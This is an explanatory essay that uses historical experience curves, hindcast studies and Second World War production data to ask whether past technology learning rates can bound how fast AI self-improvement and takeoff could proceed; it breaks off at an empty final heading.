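# Can experience curves from past technologies bound the speed of AI self-improvement?

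## What experience curves measure and what a bound would be

An experience curve relates how much a technology has improved to how much experience people have accumulated with it. Aircraft engineers drew the first well-known examples between the world wars, and researchers have since fitted similar curves to products as different as beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves AI, and if each improvement speeds up the next, progress could become very fast. But many earlier technologies improved along fairly regular curves, and if AI does too, its curve might limit the pace. Whether it can depends on which curve is used and what counts as a limit.

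### Wright's aeroplanes

Theodore Wright, an engineer at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had begun the work in 1922 with a curve through only "two or three points", according to a passage that Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, reproduces, and he corrected the curve as more data came in. On graph paper with logarithmic scales on both axes, labour per aeroplane fell along a straight line as the number of aeroplanes grew. A straight line on such paper is a power law:

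Y = aX^b

Here X is the number of aeroplanes built so far, Y is the average direct labour per aeroplane across all of them, and a is the labour for the first one. Wright put b at −0.322. Doubling X then multiplies Y by 2^(−0.322), which is 0.8, so engineers called this the "80 per cent curve". The percentage fall per doubling, here 20%, is the learning rate.

Y is the average cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, so the newest one costs less than Y. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guidance, has an example in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and the slope is 90%. The first 20 units then average $90 each. They cost $1,800 in total, and the first 10 cost $1,000, so the second 10 average $80 each. Later writers mostly applied Wright's formula to the cost of each successive unit instead. After the first few units,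 cost in both versions falls by nearly the same percentage each time the number of units built doubles.

Wright had little evidence for his 1936 curve. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's data series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and the other fewer than 40. In *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Colasuonno (1967) reports that Wright also assumed no major design change interrupted production, and that his curve for total cost changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The breaks at 1,000 and 10,000 were far beyond the production runs he had data for.

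Wright also did not claim to have measured learning alone. According to Billon, Wright gave four causes for the fall in labour: workers became more proficient, set-up time was spread over more units, larger orders justified more tooling, and better tooling and standard procedures let the factory employ less skilled people. Only the first is learning in the everyday sense. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, and that the idea had figured in military procurement for at least a decade before he published. People came to call it a learning curve anyway, as well as a "progress curve" or "experience curve". According to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow later used the finding, with the exponent rounded to one third, in his theory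 of "learning by doing".

### Three measures of experience

Wright counted aeroplanes because factories built them slowly and in small numbers, which made output per month awkward to measure. Mishina calls the choices of cumulative output and a power law both arbitrary in origin, and mentions elapsed time as the alternative to cumulative output that researchers have studied most. A third candidate is the research that went into the technology, and each choice gives a different version of the curve.

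With time on the horizontal axis the result is the generalised Moore's law, after the observation that computer chips improve at a steady yearly rate. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) observes that, taken literally, this formula makes progress inexorable, because progress depends on time and not on anything people control, such as research spending.

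With cumulative production on the axis it is Wright's law:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x the number of units ever made, and w the exponent, written here as a positive number. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for the effort people have put in. When production grows by a steady percentage each year, the two laws give the same costs over time, so it is hard to choose between them using past data.

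The version with cumulative research effort counts the combined input of researchers, experiments and, now, AI labour. It is easier to write for efficiency, the inverse of cost:

A(E) = A₁ · E^r

A is the technology's efficiency, E is cumulative research effort, and A₁ is a constant. The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Ten times the effort multiplies efficiency by about 3.2 if r = 0.5, by 10 if r = 1, and by 100 if r = 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

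### What a learning rate implies

A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−w) = 0.8, which gives w ≈ 0.32. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a factor of 1,024, cost falls to 0.8^10, or about 11% of its starting value. For cost to fall tenfold, cumulative production must grow by a factor of 10^(1/w), or roughly 1,280.

Wright's law specifies how much experience an improvement requires, but not how quickly anyone can acquire it. The tenfold fall in that calculation would take about 21 years if cumulative production doubled every two years, but a little over two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

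The answer is also very sensitive to the slope. Wright had a 95% curve for raw materials, a learning rate of only 5%. Billon cites British wartime aircraft with learning rates between 15% and 25%, and an American government study that put the wartime average for airframes at about 30%. For Boeing's B-17 bomber, Mishina's simplest regression gives 27.9% fewer labour hours per doubling. The gaps look modest until one asks how much production each rate requires:

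| Learning rate | Case | Exponent w | Growth in cumulative production for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Raw materials, Wright | 0.07 | about 33 trillion times |
| 15% | British wartime aircraft, slowest | 0.23 | about 18,400 times |
| 20% | Aircraft labour, Wright | 0.32 | about 1,280 times |
| 27.9% | B-17 labour | 0.47 | about 130 times |
| 30% | US wartime airframes, average | 0.51 | about 88 times |

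An error of ten percentage points in the learning rate, from 20% to 30%, changes the required experience by a factor of almost fifteen. Any bound on speed derived from an experience curve is therefore sensitive to errors in the learning rate.

### The terms for AI progress

For AI, the closest equivalent to falling cost is rising algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability, and they include gains from better training data. In one of their examples, the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

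Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. The estimate is the product of three yearly factors, rounded down from 11.25: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. An experience curve for AI research describes only the algorithmic factor. Hardware has its own experience curve. The investment factor is money, so if investors lost interest, effective compute would grow more slowly even if every experience curve stayed the same.

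A limit on efficiency does not directly give a limit on what AI systems can do, because effective compute is different from capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly.

Recursive self-improvement here means AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found some definitions broad enough to fit almost any technology, and a recent one that requires full automation of the research. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Recursive self-improvement need not produce this acceleration if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last. For the same reason, a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines without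 causing the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 would follow.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A gradual takeoff lasts many years, and a fast one months to a few years. To bound the speed of AI self-improvement, an experience curve would at least have to make a fast takeoff unlikely.

### Ceiling, range or conditional limit

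"Bound" could mean a hard ceiling, a speed that AI progress cannot exceed whatever anyone does. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a related kind of ceiling, in which low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. We can find that limit from what perfect code would achieve, without any record of past improvement, but it limits how far the code can improve rather than how soon.

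A curve fitted to past data cannot supply a ceiling like this. Least-squares fitting runs a line through the middle of the observations, so the technology has already done better than the line in some years and worse in others. The power law also has no floor, so cost keeps falling as long as experience grows. One could add a floor to the formula, but Colasuonno describes a disagreement among early students of aircraft costs, some of whom thought the line must eventually flatten. The economist Armen Alchian found no sign of flattening in his wartime data, but could not say what a much larger output would have shown. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect frictions to bend any runaway growth in AI into an S-shape, but they call the point where this would happen unknown, which makes the ceiling of little use to a forecaster.

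A weaker kind of bound is a range within which progress will probably fall if the future resembles the past. Experience curves give such ranges, but they widen quickly. Nagy and colleagues fitted the cost of household solar electricity from 1977 to 2009 and projected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected size of the error, and the actual cost could fall outside them. The method also assumes, as they state openly, that the same kind of process drives cost in every technology and only the parameters differ. That assumption is reasonable for solar panels, but it may not hold for AI that improves AI.

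The bound could also be conditional, giving the approximate maximum improvement to expect from a given amount of experience. If r is 1 and cumulative research effort can grow no more than tenfold in a year, then algorithmic efficiency should grow no more than about tenfold in that year. This form is the most useful for the question of takeoff because it ties improvement to how fast the inputs can grow. The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of r and of the maximum growth in research effort, and r is known only to within a range.

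### The argument in four premises

The case for a bound, in its conditional form, runs as follows.

1. AI progress follows an experience curve.
2. The past record is good enough to estimate the slope of that curve.
3. Nobody can accumulate the relevant experience arbitrarily fast.
4. The slope stays the same when AI systems replace human researchers.

If all four premises hold, AI can improve no faster than that slope and the fastest possible growth in experience allow, give or take the error in the estimate. Each can fail separately.

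The claim that AI follows an experience curve is easy to confuse with the better-established claim that neural networks follow "scaling laws", which are power laws relating a network's error to the data, parameters and computation used to train it. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, likens these laws to Wright's curve, with units of text in place of aeroplanes. But a scaling law describes how a model improves with more resources under a given method, whereas the experience curve at issue here describes how the methods themselves improve as research accumulates. A scaling law could be perfectly regular even if methods improved irregularly.

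Billon collected labour data on 54 products from three manufacturers that did not plan production around a presumed curve. A straight line on logarithmic paper fitted the data well, with a correlation above 0.90 in 50 cases. But the slopes differed so much between firms, between products and even between models of one product that he thought past slopes were a poor guide to the next model. Early data from the new product were a far better guide. In 22 of 28 cases, the first three production lots were enough to estimate the slope fairly accurately. On this evidence, AI's own record should count for more than an average over other technologies, provided that what is measured stays the same.

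How fast experience can accumulate depends on how it is measured. If the measure is elapsed time, nobody can speed it up, so the question is whether time really drives progress. If the measure is cumulative production, it is unclear whether to count models trained, answers served, or something else. A limit on the rate is most doubtful if the measure is research effort, because a company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, though it still has to supply them with chips and wait for their experiments.

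Economic models of AI research often assume that the slope is constant. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute (the computation used to test ideas) into a single quantity of research effort, which they say lets them use historical data on humans to calibrate their predictions of what AI will do. They also admit that the returns to intelligence in research are poorly understood.

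Novikov offers some theoretical support for a constant slope. In his model, a learner meets situations one after another and masters each with some probability. The shape of the learning curve depends mainly on how often each situation occurs. A long tail of rare situations produces a power law, and their frequency sets its exponent. If research works this way, the difficulty of the field determines the slope, and a new kind of researcher would have the same slope. But the model leaves out transfer and generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges. It therefore wouldn't describe an AI researcher that could use the lesson from one problem to solve ten.

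## Whether time or cumulative production predicts costs better

Estimating the slope of an experience curve requires choosing a variable for the horizontal axis. For manufactured goods, researchers have tested whether elapsed time or cumulative production would have better forecast later costs. Cumulative production gave slightly better forecasts. The difference was small because output in most of these industries grew at a steady rate.

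### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues assembled yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years without a gap. They tested six formulas from earlier work:

| Law | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
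| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | About the same as Wright |
| Generalised Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Poor, despite good fits |

They tested the formulas by hindcasting: they fitted each one to the data up to some past year, then used it to forecast the known costs of later years. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 37,745 forecast errors for the five formulas that stayed in the comparison.

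Nordhaus's law was dropped because it fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent errors on new data. It has separate terms for time and cumulative production. Because the two usually rise together, the data can't show how much of the progress to credit to each, and the law's estimate of that split may be far off even when it fits past data very well. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a law will forecast well.

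Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost. The square root of that gap grew roughly in a straight line, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by about 0.025 for each year ahead. If the logarithms are base 10, as on their charts, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them, so the choice of law matters much less than the technology being forecast.

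### Why the two laws agree

Sahal had explained in 1979 why Moore's and Wright's laws should perform alike. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

Production then reaches any level x at time t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting that time into the generalised Moore's law, C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt), gives

C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

If a cost falls exponentially over time at rate m, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, the cost follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. The fit is exact even if the cost depends only on time and not on production.

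Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this identity on 51 technologies. The price of solar panels fell at a continuous rate of 0.121 a year, or about 11%, while cumulative production grew at 0.318, or about 37%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, and fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.380. The identity also holds fairly well for very different products:

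| Product | m | g | m/g | w, fitted directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

A learning rate partly reflects how fast an industry happened to expand, and it measures the effect of experience only if experience drives the cost. Milk, for which the data track performance instead of cost, has a learning rate of 83%, while wind turbines have one of 5%, yet wind turbines improved almost twice as fast per year. Milk's rate is so high because its cumulative production grew slowly enough that it would take about a century to double, so a modest yearly improvement adds up to a huge improvement per doubling. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate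 how much was produced before each data series began, and this correction raises the exponent most for slow-growing products.

The two laws can coincide even when production is fairly irregular, because cumulative production is a running total that one boom or slump barely changes. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for annual output and 0.040 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues derive that the variance of growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of growth in annual production times tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of production. At 10% growth a year, growth in cumulative production has about 95% less variance than growth in annual production.

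Steady growth also helps explain why Goddard's law did nearly as well as the others. Goddard's *Debunking the Learning Curve* (1982) argued that every well-behaved learning curve has a matching curve in which cost depends on annual output. It attributed the savings to mechanisation and bigger plants, funded by rising demand, rather than to accumulated experience. When production grows exponentially, annual output is a fixed fraction of cumulative output, so Goddard's law gives the same cost trend as the others.

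The law that predicts costs from annual output made weaker short-range forecasts, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign that learning matters in addition to scale. That may be right, but annual output is also much more erratic than cumulative output, so forecasts based on it would be noisier even if scale were the true cause.

### Data that would separate them

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. With the solar figures above, Moore's law puts the price after ten years at 30% of its starting level, whatever happens to production. Wright's law also gives 30% if cumulative production keeps growing at 0.318 a year, but it gives 55% if that growth rate halves and 9% if it doubles.

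Nagy and colleagues say that their database did not contain enough technologies with a break of this kind, but they suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over the long run. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. One earlier study found experience curves far better than a time trend, while Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies with almost no cumulative production.

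Solar power may soon test whether time or cumulative production predicts costs better. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) estimate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept expanding at present rates, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law gives a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios. Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the choice of method an open question, and they note that this gap is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

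Data on AI have the same weakness. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that computing power and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

### How wide a ten-year forecast becomes

Nagy and colleagues fitted trend lines, which treat each year's deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

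ln C(t) = ln C(t−1) − m + shock

Each year cost falls by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. Nothing pulls the cost back to an earlier trend line. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates m from N past yearly changes, the variance of the error h years ahead is

K² · (h + h²/N)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, which has a larger effect the longer the forecast.

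Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years came in runs, and the model matched the data once Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change.

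For solar panels they had 33 yearly changes, with m = 0.10 and K = 0.15. Ten years ahead, their full formula works out as follows:

- The median price is 37% of today's.
- The 95% range, two standard deviations either side, runs from 9% to 158%.
- The chance that panels cost more than they do today is about one in twelve.

This forecast is for a technology with a long record and a reliable decline in cost. Future shocks account for about three-quarters of the variance, which more past data would not remove. With the same drift and noise but only six years of data, the range would extend to a factor of more than eight either side of the median, compared with a little over four in this forecast.

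Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A technology improving at a rate of 0.5 a year would on average have a K of about 0.4, nearly three times the solar figure. If AI algorithms resemble the other fast-moving technologies in the sample, a ten-year extrapolation of their progress would have very little predictive value.

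Lafond and colleagues built the equivalent for Wright's law by making each year's change in cost depend on that year's growth in cumulative production. If production grew steadily in the past at a rate g₁ and will grow steadily at g₂, the variance of the error (before any carry-over of shocks) is

K² · (h + (h²/N) · (g₂/g₁)²)

When g₂ equals g₁, this is the formula for the random walk. When production accelerates, the forecast becomes less certain because any error in the slope applies to more experience. With 40 past yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the second term is 2.5 if growth continues at its past rate. If the growth rate triples, the term is 22.5, more than twice the contribution of future shocks. Using an experience curve to bound the speed of AI progress would run into this problem if AI labour made research effort grow much faster than it ever has.

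In hindcasts by Lafond and colleagues, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Wright's law also had an advantage, because Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a 90% probability that solar panels will generate between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, a sixteenfold range. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, a Wright exponent of 0.38 would turn that into nearly a threefold range in cost, even if the curve itself were exact.

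Forecasts made before the outcome was known have a mixed record. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies with actual outcomes. Forecasts from experts, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of random-walk forecasts. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, however, progress more than a decade ahead was slightly slower than predicted. The energy cases are the most worrying for a limit on speed, because costs fell faster than the central forecasts.

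### Survivors and units

These results come from a selected set of technologies. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves, many from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, and they warn of a strong sample bias. A product that failed early would rarely have the ten unbroken years of cost and production figures that Nagy and colleagues required.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, cane sugar and nuclear power. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but about a fifth of even this favourable collection had no reliable downward trend. The filter also used each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could therefore be removed, along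 with the bad forecasts it would have produced. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of the sample and found that errors grew in the same way, so the result doesn't depend on a few products. But this check cannot correct for technologies that never entered the database.

How much this selection matters for AI depends on the claim. AI is clearly improving, so it would have qualified for the sample up to now. But the sample is less reliable for estimating how often a technology stalls or suddenly speeds up after a decade of good progress.

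The choice of unit can distort a curve in either direction. A television set today is much better than one from the 1950s, so the price per set understates progress. Farmer and Lafond think better units would mostly improve the forecasts, and they regard the accuracy of their own forecasts as a lower bound on what is possible. But a unit can also overstate progress if it covers only the part of a system that improves.

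Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the combined cost of installation, other equipment and permits has not fallen. Bigger turbines generate cheaper power but are probably harder to put up. A curve for turbines alone would suggest that costs can keep falling indefinitely. For the whole installation, they expect about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor near $35. Solar panels and their installation have both become about 12% cheaper a year, and there is no sign of a floor.

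The overall learning rate of a system like a wind farm declines even if each part follows its own experience curve, because the part that doesn't improve makes up a growing share of the total cost. Similarly, algorithmic efficiency could follow a very regular curve while something else limited AI systems.

### What the forecasting record supports

These studies justify extrapolating the trend for technologies that are already improving, as long as production keeps growing as before, but the error range should widen quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. Such a forecast doesn't require knowing whether time, production or something that grew alongside them caused the improvement. Moore's law is then more convenient than Wright's law, as Lafond and colleagues note, because it doesn't require a forecast of production.

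The second premise of the argument for a bound requires a slope that shows how much faster a technology would improve if experience accumulated faster, and m/g gives that slope only if experience causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues say that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not. When production grows steadily, we can't tell whether experience is the cause, so the evidence has to come from cases where something other than falling cost drove production up, as happened in American factories during the Second World War.

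## Whether producing more causes the improvement

Extrapolating an experience curve can fail when only one of the inputs behind it speeds up. If AI systems multiplied research effort tenfold within a year, chip factories and other sciences might still make only a year's usual progress. To predict the result, a forecaster would need to know how much of the past improvement came from research effort.

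The best estimates for manufactured goods come from American production in the Second World War. By these estimates, cumulative production caused between 40% and 67% of the improvement, depending on the data.

### Cheaper goods sell more

When solar panels get cheaper, people buy more of them, which raises cumulative production. Economists call this reverse causality, and a curve fitted to costs and production can't be used to separate it from learning. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as a better material from another industry.

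Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that the two problems together make estimated learning rates too high. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a simplified version of his model. Cost depends on both experience and time:

C = C₀ · x^(−w) · e^(−ut)

Here w is the true effect of cumulative production x, and u is a background rate at which cost would fall anyway. Sales depend on price, which the model sets equal to cost:

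Q = Q₀ · C^(−ε) · e^(dt)

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is how fast demand would grow at a constant price. If production grows exponentially, cumulative production grows at the same rate, and the two equations give

- yearly fall in cost = (u + wd) / (1 − wε)
- yearly growth in cumulative production = (εu + d) / (1 − wε)

Anyone who fits Wright's law to this industry will get the first rate divided by the second:

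fitted exponent = (u + wd) / (εu + d)

The fitted exponent equals w only when u is zero. Otherwise it is too high by u(1 − wε)/(εu + d), which is positive whenever wε is less than 1. (If wε were more than 1, each price cut would bring enough new sales to cause an even bigger price cut, and the model would break down.)

Suppose demand grows by 10% a year at a constant price, and a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. In the first two rows below, costs also fall by a background rate of 5% a year. The last row has no background fall. All yearly rates are continuous.

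| Case | True w | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in production | Fitted exponent | Fitted learning rate | True learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 21% | 0% |
| Some learning | 0.15 | 7.6% | 17.6% | 0.43 | 26% | 10% |
| Some learning, no background fall | 0.15 | 1.8% | 11.8% | 0.15 | 10% | 10% |

Nobody in the first industry learns anything from production, yet its fitted learning rate is about the same as the one Wright found for aeroplanes. In the second industry, the fitted curve would forecast costs perfectly as long as growth stayed steady. But if a government order suddenly raised cumulative production tenfold, the curve would predict a fall in cost to 37% of the old level, when the cost would actually fall only to 71%.

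Nordhaus also ran two tests on real data and found that learning rates changed a lot with the specification. He was concerned about climate models that choose among energy technologies by cost, because they will favour whichever technology has the most inflated learning rate.

Adding a time trend to the regression, the obvious remedy, rarely works when production grows steadily, for the same reason that Nordhaus's two-term law did badly in hindcasts. Lafond and colleagues report that doing so with Nordhaus's data changed some exponents more than tenfold.

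### An army that bought regardless of price

During the Second World War, demand for American weapons depended little on their cost. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria officials weighed when placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had dropped price and kept only three criteria: fast delivery, keeping the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in August 1943 that in a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

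Cost had some effect on demand. A firm that cut its costs could hope for more orders, and officials may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues think these effects were limited because manufacturers were working near full capacity and the armed forces needed ships, bombers and fighters at the same time.

Wartime data are also useful because monthly production rose steeply, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and then fell, while cumulative production kept rising. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. One would expect this if the savings came from cumulative production or time, but not if they came from high monthly volume.

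Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when Boeing scaled down B-17 production, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the savings. But in the larger wartime dataset, Lafond and colleagues found that monthly output had very little effect after they accounted for experience and time.

The war only partly separated cumulative production from time. The correlation between the two was between 0.59 and 0.86 in the three datasets that Lafond and colleagues assembled. In an earlier study of the chemical industry, the comparable correlations were all above 0.90.

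### Three sets of wartime data

The first set has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Most are for particular aircraft at particular plants, 5 are for ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives, for products from jeeps to gliders. The second set has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives, and the team matched them to monthly output. The third set has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department over 44 months.

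For the labour and contract data, their preferred method used monthly changes:

change in ln C = −u − w · (change in ln x) + noise

The constant, u, is how much cost falls in a month when experience stays the same. Working with changes removes fixed differences between products, so a bomber and a jeep can go into the same regression. The handbook gives only two costs per product, so the analysis of its data uses the change between the two dates. It relies on the time gap and the growth in experience varying from product to product.

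| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Monthly time trend | Time trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.253 | 0.217 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Munitions costs | 0.8% | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.4% | 54% |

The average share is close to half, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The bias that Nordhaus predicted also appears. Including a time trend lowers the exponent by 14% for labour hours and by 44% for both munitions costs and contract prices. The learning rates are then 14% for labour hours, 4% for munitions costs and 7% for contract prices, all well below Wright's 20%.

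The evidence for an effect of experience is strongest for labour hours and weakest for contract prices, where neither experience nor time is statistically significant when the regression includes both. That regression also leaves out the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing at rising prices. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend in their *Online Appendix* (2021), the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, but the margin of error was so wide that the original estimate could still be right.

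The labour result is also less stable than its small standard error suggests. When Lafond and colleagues used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the exponent halved to 0.109 and the time trend rose to 3.6% a month, which would account for more than half of the total fall. In some other specifications, the beneficial time trend disappeared and experience accounted for the whole fall. Half is a reasonable central estimate of experience's share, but the data do not determine it precisely.

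The results also depend on how much people had produced before the war, which nobody knows for most products. For aircraft, the team assumed that prewar production totaled about a fifth of wartime output. Doubling or halving all these guesses for the contract data barely changes the conclusion, but if the true figures were a twentieth of the guesses, the time trend would explain the entire fall in prices.

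The time trend is also hard to interpret. For labour hours it is about 23% a year, far too fast for ordinary economy-wide progress. The country was rapidly building factories and machine tools, and military research was growing quickly too. Some of this "background" progress probably came from the war effort and would not have happened in peacetime.

### Research, machinery and new materials

Even the part of the improvement credited to experience may not come from workers learning. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their experience variable would pick up anything that tended to grow with a product's cumulative output, including research on how to make the product.

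Research was the main reason for the steepest learning curves at one large chemical company. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) estimated curves for 221 of the company's specialty chemicals, then used detailed company records and staff knowledge to find out why some costs had fallen faster than others. The company had undertaken specific initiatives on the products with the steepest curves, particularly research on the production process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that research.

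Cumulative output still mattered, because a chemical that had sold well was likely to go on selling well. The same saving per kilogram is worth more on a product with large future sales, so the company had more reason to look for savings on these chemicals. If this is the usual mechanism, a sudden rise in output would lower costs only if it changed how much managers expected to sell, and a credible promise of future orders could lower costs before the factory had made anything extra. The study covers a single firm, so we can't tell from it how common this is. The incentive was probably weaker in the wartime factories, because the government renegotiated contracts based on actual costs and let firms keep only a limited profit.

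The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War, were long a standard example of learning by doing. A 1965 analysis attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning from production. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of investment in the yards and ship quality to re-examine the case. Including the investment figures changed the estimated rate of learning considerably, and Lafond and colleagues interpret the results as showing that most of the gain in labour productivity came from additional capital. Thompson also found that part of the measured gain came from building lower-quality ships.

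This matters for the wartime estimates because the labour data, which include Liberty ships, do not measure machinery. If a new crane replaces twenty workers, the labour hours per ship fall, and the saving appears in the regression as an effect of experience or of time, depending on when the crane arrived. The munitions data avoid part of this problem because they include costs other than labour, and they show a much smaller effect of experience.

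Some technologies improve before they are produced commercially, and *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines how. Funk's later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, describes a sample of 13 science-based technologies in which new materials accounted for most of the rapid gains in performance and cost. Wright's law can't describe improvement before commercial production, because cumulative production is zero or close to it. A curve based on research effort might still fit, since laboratory work was accumulating during that time.

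These cases are a better guide to a technology like AI than the wartime factories, which mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing, for example, froze the design of the B-17 after building only 134 of the nearly 7,000 it would make. Lafond and colleagues warn that this focus on fixed designs limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs, as AI systems often do.

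### A sudden tenfold rise in experience

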